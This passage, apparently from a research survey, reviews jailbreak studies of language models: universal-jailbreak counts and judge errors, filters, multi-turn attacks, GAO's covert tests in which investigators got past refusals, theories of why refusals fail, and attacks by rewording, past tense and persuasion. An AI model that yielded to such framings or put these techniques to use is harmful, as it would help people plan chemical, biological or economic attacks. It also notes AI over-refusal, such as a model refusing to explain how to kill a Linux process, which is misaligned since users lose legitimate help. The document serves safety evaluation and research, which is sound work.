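The 75% threshold is stricter than it looks because the automatic judge missed many successful attacks. It counted an answer only if the answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. People who checked 600 responses by hand found that the judge had wrongly counted 2% of failed attacks as successful and missed 24% of successful ones. At those error rates, a framing would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to record 75%. Since hundreds of framings passed, the judge must have missed fewer of the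 answers that the strongest framings produced. The true number of universal jailbreaks is still probably higher than the count.

The problem is worst in biology, where the judge missed a third of the successful attacks. If it missed the same share for a particular framing, that framing would score only 67% even if it worked every time. The zero biological jailbreaks recorded for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

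Judge errors probably do not explain the clean results for Anthropic and OpenAI. Human reviewers read 100 randomly chosen responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, all to adversarial framings, and found no successful attacks after a second review. If either model had often answered in ways the judge missed, some of those answers should have appeared in the sample.

### Blocked requests and harm recognition

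Timm and colleagues tested the models through their providers' APIs, so the results reflect external filters as well as refusal training. To gauge the filters' effect, they also sent every request without an adversarial framing and recorded how often the API rejected it before the model generated any text. The figures in the table are averages of the results for the two halves of the test set.

| Plain requests blocked | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
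|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5's clean result shows that its safeguards as a whole worked well, but it provides almost no evidence about the model's refusal training, because Anthropic's filter blocked every plain request. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative because OpenAI's filter let through nearly all the plain chemical requests, and the model still gave no harmful answer to any of them. Refusal training was probably a large part of the reason, although an output filter could have contributed. The test does not show which safeguard stopped the same requests when they had an adversarial framing.

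Biology is the only domain in which all four providers blocked most of the plain requests, and the only one in which none of the four models had a universal jailbreak. This suggests that filters provide much of the protection, although the judge's high miss rate in biology could also have contributed to the pattern. A partial filter seems to help much less. Grok 4.5's interface blocked 39% of the plain chemical requests, but a universal jailbreak for them was cheaper to find than one for any other domain. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of safeguards.

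Almost none of the failures came from requests that the models would have answered when asked plainly. The researchers sent each plain request ten times and counted it as answered if even one reply was harmful. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. All 17 were technical questions with no stated purpose.

The models could also correctly classify the requests as harmful. Timm and colleagues asked each model to label every request as harmful or harmless, without answering it. All four models labelled all 360 requests as harmful, except for one explosives request that Grok 4.5 labelled harmless. The researchers counted a blocked attempt as a "harmful" label, so Claude Fable 5's perfect score may come entirely from its filter. Filtering is unlikely to explain the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 on explosives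 and cyberattacks, because their providers had blocked none of the plain requests in those areas.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 therefore answered framed versions of requests that they would classify as harmful when worded plainly. Not knowing which subjects are dangerous can't explain those failures. But the labelling test used only the plain wording, so the framing may still have kept the models from recognizing the requests as harmful.

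### Single prompts and conversations

The framings in that test could not adapt to a refusal, whereas a person can rephrase the request, split it into parts or approach it gradually. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single-prompt attacks with attacks that continue over several turns of a conversation. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells protection for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need it.

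Their May 2026 report covers 15 closed models. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and together they received 6,986 attacks across 1,456 conversations. An attack counted as successful if it achieved the attacker's objective. The table shows the attack success rates for six of the models, including one in two settings.

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
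| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Single-prompt tests can miss differences in safety between models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked almost equally safe on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude in conversations.

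The Amazon models moved in the opposite direction, possibly because the two tests used different material. Cisco's researchers deliberately included many single prompts known to succeed often, and the conversations had their own set of topics. The change in a model's score therefore combines the effects of persistence and of different requests. Comparisons between models on the single prompts are more reliable, because every model received the same ones.

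The conversation figures also depend on the counting method, since they measure the share of attacks that succeeded and the average conversation contained 4.8 attacks. The share of conversations with at least one success could be considerably higher, and it is the relevant figure if an attacker needs only one harmful answer.

However, the test may make the products look worse than they are. Conley and Chang measured the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product may have. Their categories also include profanity and the misuse of brands, so a successful attack in their test can be much less serious than getting an answer about chemical weapons. They took the success and failure labels from Cisco's existing process and did not recheck them.

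The two rows for Grok 4.1 Fast are the cleanest comparison in the study because they cover the same model and test, with only the reasoning setting changed. Turning reasoning on halved the attack success rate in conversations. Timm and colleagues suggest that reasoning can have such an effect because more of it gives a model more opportunity to identify an adversarial framing and gives a monitor more text in which to detect one.

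### The US government's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and investigations for Congress, had human investigators test finished products. In April 2026 it identified the four most-used AI platforms as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, an attack causing mass casualties or one causing economic harm.

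GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reported that all four platforms tested produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The investigators' prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, the removal of information and account suspensions, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. They then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to confirm that the information was viable.

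GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but the platforms assembled it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators tested each platform only once. GAO did not disclose which platform produced which result. Four successes in four attempts show that a determined person could defeat each product's safeguards at the time, but not how often such a person would succeed or which product was the hardest to defeat.

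Each platform's safeguards triggered during the session, so a test that scored messages one at a time would have recorded some correct refusals. But the investigators kept trying after the refusals and eventually got what they wanted. The weakness was therefore partly in how the platforms responded after a refusal.

### Why the clean results and the failures can both be right

If a tester tries ten framings on 100 forbidden requests, and each framing gets answers to a different ten of them, the average attack success rate is 10%. No framing reaches the 75% needed to count as a universal jailbreak, but a person who tries all ten framings on every request will get all 100 answers.

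Timm and colleagues counted universal jailbreaks, which are framings that work across a whole domain. GAO's investigators needed only enough answers to complete one task, and they could use a different approach for each part of it. A model with no universal jailbreaks can therefore still fail a test like GAO's.

Persistence probably made a large difference. The investigators had hours to react to refusals, while the fixed framings allowed one message and at most a scripted follow-up. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target because of their cost, but note that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Cisco's figures for GPT-5.4 are consistent with this, although they can't isolate the effect of persistence.

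GAO's mass-casualty scenario involved a domain that Timm and colleagues also tested, but its economic scenario fell largely outside their five domains. Their technical requests were for specialised information with little legitimate use, whereas putting together a plan from existing information may involve many questions that look harmless on their own. This gives both the model and a filter less to detect.

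The model versions may also have differed. GAO ran its tests in spring 2026, while Timm and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June and their successors two weeks later. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since its tests. GAO redacted the model details from its report, so outsiders can't check whether both studies tested the same versions.

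The published results do not show which of these differences mattered most. A direct test would be to give GAO's investigators the same 12 hours with the July models and compare how far they got with each version. Running the 1,500 fixed framings on the spring versions would also help. If those versions had no universal jailbreaks either, the newer safeguards could not be the main reason for the difference.

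### What counts as a failure

Two tests can also score the same reply differently. MLCommons judges whether a response is hazardous, whereas Li and colleagues, in their August 2026 study of plain requests, judged whether the model complied. A careful general answer to a legal question could pass the first test and fail the second. This may partly explain why the systems in the MLCommons test had a safe rate of 85% for specialised advice, while the models that Li and colleagues tested declined only 47% of requests for it. The two groups also used different models and prompts, so the different criteria can't be the only cause.

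Some replies begin with an apology and then provide the harmful material. A program that searches for stock refusal phrases, like the one Mittal used, may count these replies as refusals. Timm and colleagues counted them as successful attacks, and counted replies that opened with apparent agreement but gave no useful detail as failed attacks.

An answer can also comply with a harmful request but be inaccurate. Timm and colleagues required enough detail for an expert to assess the harmful instructions, but did not check their accuracy. GAO did check, so each of its four results is stronger evidence of danger than a single success in an automated test. Such checking takes too much work to repeat readily for thousands of replies.

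None of these tests penalises over-refusal, so a useless model that rejected every message would have no universal jailbreaks and an attack success rate of zero. Anthropic's filter blocked all 360 plain requests to Claude Fable 5, but Timm and colleagues did not send harmless questions on the same subjects, so their results don't show whether it would also have blocked harmless questions from, for example, a chemistry student.

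Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* on 1 December 2026. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. It covers 56 models and draws on five evaluations, four of them public. The firm developed the fifth to test whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

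The index includes only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right response, and data privacy, where the answer depends heavily on context. A high score is therefore little evidence of how a model handles several of the categories in which refusals are most uneven.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own interfaces, and runs models with published weights on its own computers without a filter. This matches what an attacker would face, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filter out. A closed model may therefore score higher than an open one because of its filter, even if its refusal training is no better.

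## What are the two standard explanations for the failures?

When a model refuses a plain request but answers it under an adversarial framing, researchers usually turn to two explanations that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. The first, competing objectives, is that the framing makes safety conflict with something else the model learned to do. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that the framing puts the request in a form that the model can understand but its refusal training did not cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the second idea, and gives languages that are rare in the training data as an example of inputs on which safeguards can fail.

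### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse forbidden requests. For most prompts these aims are compatible. When a user asks for a soup recipe, giving one follows the instruction and also matches what usually comes next in ordinary text. Competing objectives arise when a prompt makes the aims conflict.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a cinema without paying and adds a harmless instruction about the form of the answer that an ordinary refusal would break. The developer has trained the model to follow harmless instructions, so the model is more likely to begin its reply as instructed. After that beginning, a refusal would be an odd continuation of the text, and pretraining has made such continuations improbable. The model may therefore go on to answer, even though the question is in plain English.

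Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model's abilities carry over to new kinds of input but its refusals do not. Pretraining uses a much larger and more varied collection of text than refusal training does, so a model learns to handle many kinds of input for which it has seen few or no refusals. If the same user asks the cinema question in a rare language or a simple code, the model may understand and answer it, even though no instruction conflicts with safety.

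### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues used the two explanations to design new framings, which they tested on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave each model 32 requests on subjects such as theft, weapons and hate speech. Half came from OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4 and the rest from Anthropic's earlier adversarial testing. The developers had used such examples to guide their safety training, so the models should have been likely to refuse these requests.

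The experiment had 30 conditions, including the plain request, single framings, combinations of framings, and altered versions used as controls. The researchers tested Claude in 29 of them because it lacked a setting that one condition required. They labelled the replies by hand. For some of the conditions, the table shows the share of the 32 requests that each model answered.

| Condition | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
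|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Required wording | 28% | 22% | 0% |
| Required wording, neutral control | 3% | 6% | 0% |
| Restricted wording | 28% | 25% | 16% |
| Restricted wording, reversed control | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Role play (the type most effective on GPT-4) | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Encoded text | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Most effective combination | 3% | 94% | 84% |
| At least one framing succeeded | 100% | 100% | 100% |

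The researchers then tried the three most effective framings on another 317 requests written by GPT-4. They did not look at these requests until they had collected the data. At least one of the three framings worked on 96% of the requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic have long since replaced both models, so these rates are out of date. The comparisons between conditions matter more because they test the explanations.

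Two pairs of conditions test the competing objectives explanation. In the first pair, the framing required certain wording in the answer, while the control required neutral wording that left room for a refusal. GPT-4 answered seven of the 32 requests (22%) under the framing and two (6%) under the control. In the second pair, the framing restricted the wording of the answer, and the control reversed the restrictions. GPT-4 answered eight requests (25%) under the framing and none under the control. The controls had much the same layout as the framings, so the models were not simply failing on any prompt that looked strange. With so few requests, the first difference could be chance, but chance is much less likely to produce the second.

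Claude v1.3 did best on role play, which Anthropic appears to have trained it to refuse. Wei and colleagues write that no role-play framing worked on Claude, although in their full results one framing combined with another technique got answers to three of the 32 requests. This resistance also kept Claude from answering a harmless question about a mythical creature under two of the role-play framings. It gave little protection against other techniques, since Claude answered more than a third of the encoded requests and most requests under the most effective combination of techniques.

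The clearest sign of mismatched generalisation is a weakness in GPT-4 that GPT-3.5 did not have. GPT-3.5 answered almost none of the encoded requests, but it was not refusing them. Its replies missed the point 91% of the time, and it also failed a harmless question in the same code. GPT-4 could read the code and answered 34% of the requests, so its greater ability had opened a gap in its safeguards. It refused the other 66%, so its refusal training did carry over to encoded text most of the time.

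### How the two explanations fit together

The reinforcement learning objective described earlier gives each explanation a place in a single equation. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of the objective's best solution for a given prompt x. Setting the derivative for each reply y to zero, with the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

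$$
\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + c
$$

where π* is the best possible model and c is the same for every reply. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, arrive at the same solution by treating the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as new evidence.

Now suppose there are only two possible replies, a refusal R and an answer A. Subtracting the equation for A from the equation for R removes c:

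$$
\log \frac{\pi^*(R \mid x)}{\pi^*(A \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(R \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,R) - r(x,A)}{\beta}
$$

The left side is the log-odds of refusing, which is zero when a refusal and an answer are equally likely and positive when a refusal is more likely. The first term on the right is the same log-odds for the reference model, which is the model before this stage of training. The second is the extra reward for refusing, divided by the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

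Competing objectives shrink the first term. If a framing makes a refusal an unnatural continuation, the reference model gives it a very low probability, and the penalty makes it harder for training to raise it. Mismatched generalisation shrinks the second term. If refusal training did not cover prompts of this form, the extra reward for refusing has little or no effect on how the model responds to them. Wei and colleagues do not write out this equation, but they name the KL penalty as a reason safety training has to be traded off against pretraining.

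If the second term is 7, training multiplies the odds of refusing by e⁷, or about 1,097. A reference model that refuses a plain request 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9, so training raises its refusal rate to about 99%. If a framing cuts the reference model's refusal rate to 0.01%, the same multiplication raises it to only about 10%. The table gives other cases.

| Case | Reference model's refusal rate | Second term | Refusal rate after training |
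|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10% | 7 | 99% |
| Strongly competing objectives | 0.01% | 7 | 10% |
| Complete mismatch | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Mildly competing objectives | 1% | 7 | 92% |
| Partial mismatch | 10% | 3 | 69% |
| Both of the milder problems | 1% | 3 | 17% |

The size of the penalty explains the second row. Raising the refusal rate from 0.01% to 99% would increase the reward by about 6.9β, but the penalty would be larger, at about 9.1β. Starting from 10%, the reward would increase by about 6.2β and the penalty would be only 2.2β.

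The last three rows suggest why combinations did so well in the 2023 experiment. A model that refuses most of the time under either of two framings can answer most of the time when they are combined, because their effects on the log-odds add up.

Under the equation, a model can also fail in a way that fits neither explanation. In the 2023 study by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying that were asked without any framing. If OpenAI never rewarded refusals on that subject, the second term would have been zero or negative no matter how familiar the wording was.

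### What the equation leaves out

The equation assumes that training finds the best probabilities for each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt changes its replies to others. Developers also stop training before it reaches the optimum. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways training can go wrong. The reward may not capture what the developer wants, or the model may fall short of the behaviour the reward favours.

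The assumption matters most for mismatched generalisation. When a kind of prompt never appears in training, the second term represents whatever change in behaviour carries over from other prompts. The equation cannot predict how large that change will be. It shows how a failure to generalise would affect the refusal rate, but not when one will happen.

Real models also have many ways to refuse or answer. The equation still works if R and A stand for the two groups of replies, but the second term then depends on an average over each group. Commercial developers publish little about their training, so no outsider can check how closely their methods match this objective. The numbers in the illustration are therefore not estimates for any product.

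### Direct tests of the explanations

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their explanations only indirectly, because they had no access to the models' training data or weights. Their controls show that certain wordings made a difference, but not which part of the training was responsible. Other researchers have since tested the explanations by changing the training.

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) changed the first term of the equation. They argue that the KL penalty preserves harmful answers because it ties the new model to a reference model that still gives those answers some probability. They trained an openly available model by direct preference optimisation, which has the same ideal solution as the reinforcement learning described above. For harmful prompts only, they added an instruction to respond safely when computing the reference model's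 probabilities, which should make safe replies more probable under that model.

The change helped only moderately. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average success rate across plain requests and ten kinds of attack fell from 42.0% to 37.0%. On 100 requests from another set, AdvBench, it fell from 28.4% to 20.9%. When the researchers added the safety instruction to the harmless prompts as well, the model became less safe, so the benefit came from treating harmful prompts differently. These results support the claim that the reference model contributes to the failures, but they don't show how much, because the added instruction may have made refusals only slightly more probable.

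In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small models (about three million weights) from scratch, so they knew exactly what the safety training contained. The models learned an artificial language in which each input combined operations with the symbols they applied to. Whether an input counted as unsafe depended on the combination, much as "design" is harmless when followed by "a bicycle" but not by "a bomb". Safety training taught the models to respond to unsafe inputs with a "null" symbol, which stood for a refusal.

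To test mismatched generalisation, Jain and colleagues left two of the 12 operations out of the safety training, although each had the same meaning as an operation they included. After direct preference optimisation, one model gave the null response to ordinary unsafe inputs with 99.6% accuracy. On unsafe inputs that contained an omitted operation, it carried out the instructions with 96.1% accuracy. The model already understood the omitted operations, so this is direct evidence that a gap in safety training can cause the failure. But the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models, because GPT-4 refused most of the encoded requests in the 2023 experiment, whereas this small model hardly refused at all.

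The evidence for competing objectives is weaker. Jain and colleagues represented competing objectives by mixing safe and unsafe elements in one input, and two versions of this attack succeeded 31.5% and 97.2% of the time against the same model. But the safety training used only inputs that were wholly safe or wholly unsafe, so the mixed inputs were also unfamiliar, and mismatched generalisation could account for these failures too. Inside the model, successful attacks of both kinds looked much like safe inputs.

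### Where the categories overlap

Role play is hard to assign to either category. Wei and colleagues treat the popular role-play framings as cases of competing objectives, because these framings give the model detailed instructions to follow. Yet Claude resisted them, apparently because Anthropic had trained it on harmful role play, and wider training is the natural remedy for mismatched generalisation. In the equation, more refusal training on role play raises the second term, which can make up for a low first term. We therefore can't tell from a remedy's success which term was the problem.

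Encoded text, the usual example of mismatched generalisation, isn't a pure case either. GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests under the main version, which encoded the request and also called for an unusual form of answer. It answered 9% when only the request was encoded and 6% when only the answer had to be. Most of the effect came from combining an unfamiliar input with an instruction about the output. Wei and colleagues note the similarity to framings that they class as competing objectives.

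The two terms of the equation can also change together. The reference model has usually had some refusal training in the supervised stage, so unfamiliar wording can lower its log-odds of refusing as well. Because the reward combines helpfulness with safety, a harmless instruction can raise the reward for answering and so shrink the second term.

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, tried to make the categories more precise by defining them in terms of training data. Within the pretraining text, they mark out the replies that the later training data classes as helpful and those it classes as harmful. The competing objectives category covers replies classed as both, and mismatched generalisation covers pretraining text that lies outside the later data.

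They add a third weakness, lack of robustness, in parts of the harmful region that have too few training examples. There, small changes to a prompt can alter the reply, even ones a person would consider unimportant. A fourth class contains attacks that combine at least two of these weaknesses.

This scheme improves on the original definitions because anyone with the training data could in principle check where a case belongs. But developers keep that data private, and Peláez-González and colleagues sorted published attacks by judgment, not experiment. The difference between too few examples and none is also a matter of degree, and both would appear in the equation as a small second term.

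The two schemes also classify similar attacks differently. Wei and colleagues put prompts that ask the model to begin its answer in a particular way under competing objectives. Peláez-González and colleagues put attacks that insert an opening directly into the model's reply under mismatched generalisation. The second method requires control over the model's output, but both rely on the model continuing an answer that has already begun. If specialists can categorise such similar attacks differently, the labels are a poor basis for counting how many failures have each cause.

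*The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) instead groups both explanations under a broader problem, objective mismatch, in which the stages of training have aims that do not fully agree. This problem also includes over-refusal. For example, Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently confusing it with killing a living creature. The broader category covers more failures but gives less guidance on what to fix than the original two explanations, which suggest either changing what training rewards and preserves or widening the range of prompts it covers.

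### Explaining a failure after the fact

Almost every adversarial framing contains some instruction, and almost every one looks different from most refusal training examples. So after a framing has worked, a researcher can nearly always apply one explanation or the other. The illustration above has the same problem, because strongly competing objectives and a complete mismatch both produce a refusal rate of 10%.

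*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) treats the success of combined framings as a test of mismatched generalisation, on the grounds that combining framings takes a prompt further from the training data. The combinations in the 2023 experiment were based on both explanations.

Wei and colleagues also used the two explanations to design framings. Their best combination worked on 94% of the 32 requests for GPT-4, compared with 75% for the best framing they took from a public website. This shows that the explanations are useful for finding weaknesses, but it is less convincing evidence that they are correct, because many of the other framings failed. Of the 29 conditions tried on Claude, 13 produced no harmful answers, and most of those 13 were real framings rather than controls. The explanations did not predict which framings would work. The test on 317 further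 requests doesn't settle whether the explanations are correct either, because it measured whether the same framings worked on new requests, not whether the explanations could predict the success of new framings.

A fairer test would set the prediction in advance. Researchers could measure how often a reference model refuses under a given framing and how much higher a reward model scores a refusal than an answer. The equation would then give the final model's expected refusal rate. If the final model refused about that often, and the reference model had seldom refused, competing objectives would be the better explanation. If the final model refused much less often than expected, the training probably failed to carry over to that framing. One of the copies of OLMo 3 from each stage of training could serve as the reference model, but researchers would still need a suitable reward model.

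### Scale and safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what training optimises, which stays the same as a model grows. The researchers suggest that a full solution may require developers to build human values into pretraining instead of adding them afterwards. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, because a larger model can handle more kinds of input, and refusal training has to cover all of them.

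Later evidence mostly supports the narrow claim that size alone does not help. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no correlation between the size of small models and their average attack success rate (0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). For some attacks written in natural language, the larger models did worse. Models trained on more text tended to resist plain harmful requests better, but the models also differed in other ways, so neither correlation establishes a cause.

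*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that larger models were not consistently harder to attack unless they had explicit safety training. When trained on adversarial examples, larger models needed fewer examples to improve but used computing power less efficiently. Attackers had the advantage at every size tested, though the trend suggested that defenders might eventually gain it. The experiments tested classification tasks such as spotting spam, not refusals, but they still suggest that size can help when combined with the right training, which Wei and colleagues do not deny.

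A product can become more capable without becoming easier to attack. In 2026, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which are both far more capable than the models of 2023. But the companies that made them had also changed the training and added external filters, so the result does not show that scale was responsible.

It is harder to say whether the problem is permanent. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* and suggest that safe behaviour may be inherently harder to carry over to new tasks than ability is. Su and colleagues prove that jailbreaks are unavoidable under certain assumptions, including that safety training leaves harmful answers possible and that an attacker can shift the model's probabilities by a certain amount. They count an attack as successful once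 the chance of a harmful answer passes a threshold, which they say should be very small. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect some remaining risk, but it could hold both for a model that answers one forbidden request in a thousand and for one that answers half of them.

Wei and colleagues conclude from these arguments that developers may need safety-capability parity, meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, if the main model can read a code but the filter cannot, the filter cannot recognise a forbidden request written in that code. Human reviewers may have the same trouble with disguised text. As models learn to read and write in more ways, a simpler safeguard will miss more forbidden requests.

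A simple filter could avoid this problem by blocking everything it can't read, which takes no special ability. But it would also block harmless requests in unusual forms, much as Claude v1.3 failed to answer a harmless question under role play. Parity is therefore necessary only if the developer wants the model to keep helping with every kind of input it can understand. Developers of general-purpose products that people use in many languages and formats usually want this.

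## How far does refusal carry to unfamiliar wordings and settings?

In October 2026, researchers reported that seven leading models refused 73% of written requests for help with a set of dangerous physical tasks, but only 19% when the same models controlled a simulated robot arm. Much smaller changes, such as putting a question in the past tense, have also weakened refusals. The measured size of the effect depends on how many attempts a test allows and whether it includes harmless requests for comparison.

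### Natural rewordings of refused requests

The smallest change is to ask for nearly the same thing in different words. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) starts from JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. The researchers had a language model write about 1,000 paraphrases of each request and, separately, about 1,000 related questions, which could add details. They did not ask it for prompts that would get past a refusal.

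The table gives the results for three models. When the researchers sent each original request once, none of the three gave an unsafe answer. With 100 attempts per request, each model gave at least one unsafe answer to only 2% or 3% of the requests.

| | GPT-4o | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with at least one unsafe answer, paraphrases | 67% | 53% | 68% |
| Requests with at least one unsafe answer, related questions | 89% | 91% | 89% |
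| Requests with at least ten unsafe answers, paraphrases | 38% | 24% | 33% |
| Requests with at least ten unsafe answers, related questions | 68% | 50% | 68% |
| Average share of paraphrases answered unsafely | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Average share of related questions answered unsafely | 3.6% | 1.9% | 4.5% |

In the first two rows, a request counts as a failure if any of its rewordings worked. The last two rows show that a typical rewording did not work. GPT-4o gave no unsafe answer to about 98% of the rewordings, so its refusals almost always carried over to new wordings. But someone willing to try hundreds of rewordings would usually find one that worked.

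With so many attempts, small errors by the judge also matter. If it wrongly marked one safe reply in a thousand as unsafe, about 63% of the requests would show at least one false success. That error rate would almost never produce ten false successes for the same request, so the middle rows are more reliable. The judge also assessed each reply against the reworded question, so a success means that the model answered a harmful question, but not necessarily the original one.

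Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the newer models were trained on the JailbreakBench requests themselves. GPT-3.5, an older model, answered 29% of the original requests on a single attempt. If this suspicion is correct, the newer models' near-perfect record on the original wording overstates how well they handle harmful requests that were not in their training data.

The results also varied by subject. In a separate test of an early 2024 version of GPT-4, at least one paraphrase worked for eight of the ten requests about malware, but for only one of ten about disinformation and one of ten about physical harm.

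*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that natural rewording, with no attacker involved, can still cause a model and the filter that protects it to fail on the same requests. The paper attributes this partly to both systems treating explicit language as a sign of harm. A request that describes the same harm less explicitly can therefore get past both.

Larger changes in style have larger effects. In the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, restyled requests succeeded about 17% of the time against Anthropic's models, 42% against OpenAI's, and more than 65% against those of several other providers. The gap in success rate between original and restyled requests appeared across the hazard categories, so it did not come from one neglected subject.

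### Questions about the past

Someone who asks how people used to get into cinemas without paying is requesting much the same information as someone who asks how to do it now. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested this change of tense on the 100 JailbreakBench requests. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite each request in the past tense up to 20 times, and counted a request as a success if at least one version got an unsafe answer. They repeated the test with the future tense.

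| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

The 88% success rate for GPT-4o depends on allowing 20 attempts per request and on the judge used. A single past-tense version worked on 57% of the requests, which is the fairer comparison with the 1% for a direct request. With a different judge, the 20-attempt success rate was 65%.

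The future tense is a control for unfamiliar grammar. If any change of tense had been enough, the past and future tenses would have worked about equally well, but for Claude the past tense was about ten times as effective. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two possible reasons for the difference: refusal training may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent. Summaries of the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 models support the second explanation. They often described a request as possibly harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was historical.

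External filters had a similar weakness. OpenAI's filter for the o1 models blocked 78% of the direct requests on average but 27% of the past-tense ones.

The researchers then added the missing examples to training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations mixed with 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. When refusals made up 2% of the mixture, past-tense requests succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 74% for the original model. At 5%, none succeeded, but refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. Those harmless requests were not in the past tense, so the experiment doesn't show whether the retrained model would still answer a student's question about the history of a crime.

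These models are now old. Hajizadeh (2026) found in *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* that newer OpenAI models refused a related framing that GPT-4o often answered, but did not refuse every variation of it.

### Persuasion

Unlike a change of tense, a persuasive appeal can leave the question as it is and change only the reasons for answering it. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven such appeals at the University of Pennsylvania. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on, for help making six regulated substances. For each appeal they wrote a control prompt of similar length, tone and context without the appeal. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance and prompt, or 126,000 in all.

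Compliance rose from 35.3% under the controls to 51.3% under persuasion.

| Principle | What the appeal relies on | Control | With persuasion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has already granted a related request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | Other people do the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | The standing of the person asking | 25% | 35% | 10 |
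| Scarcity | Limited time | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | A favour from the user | 24% | 31% | 7 |

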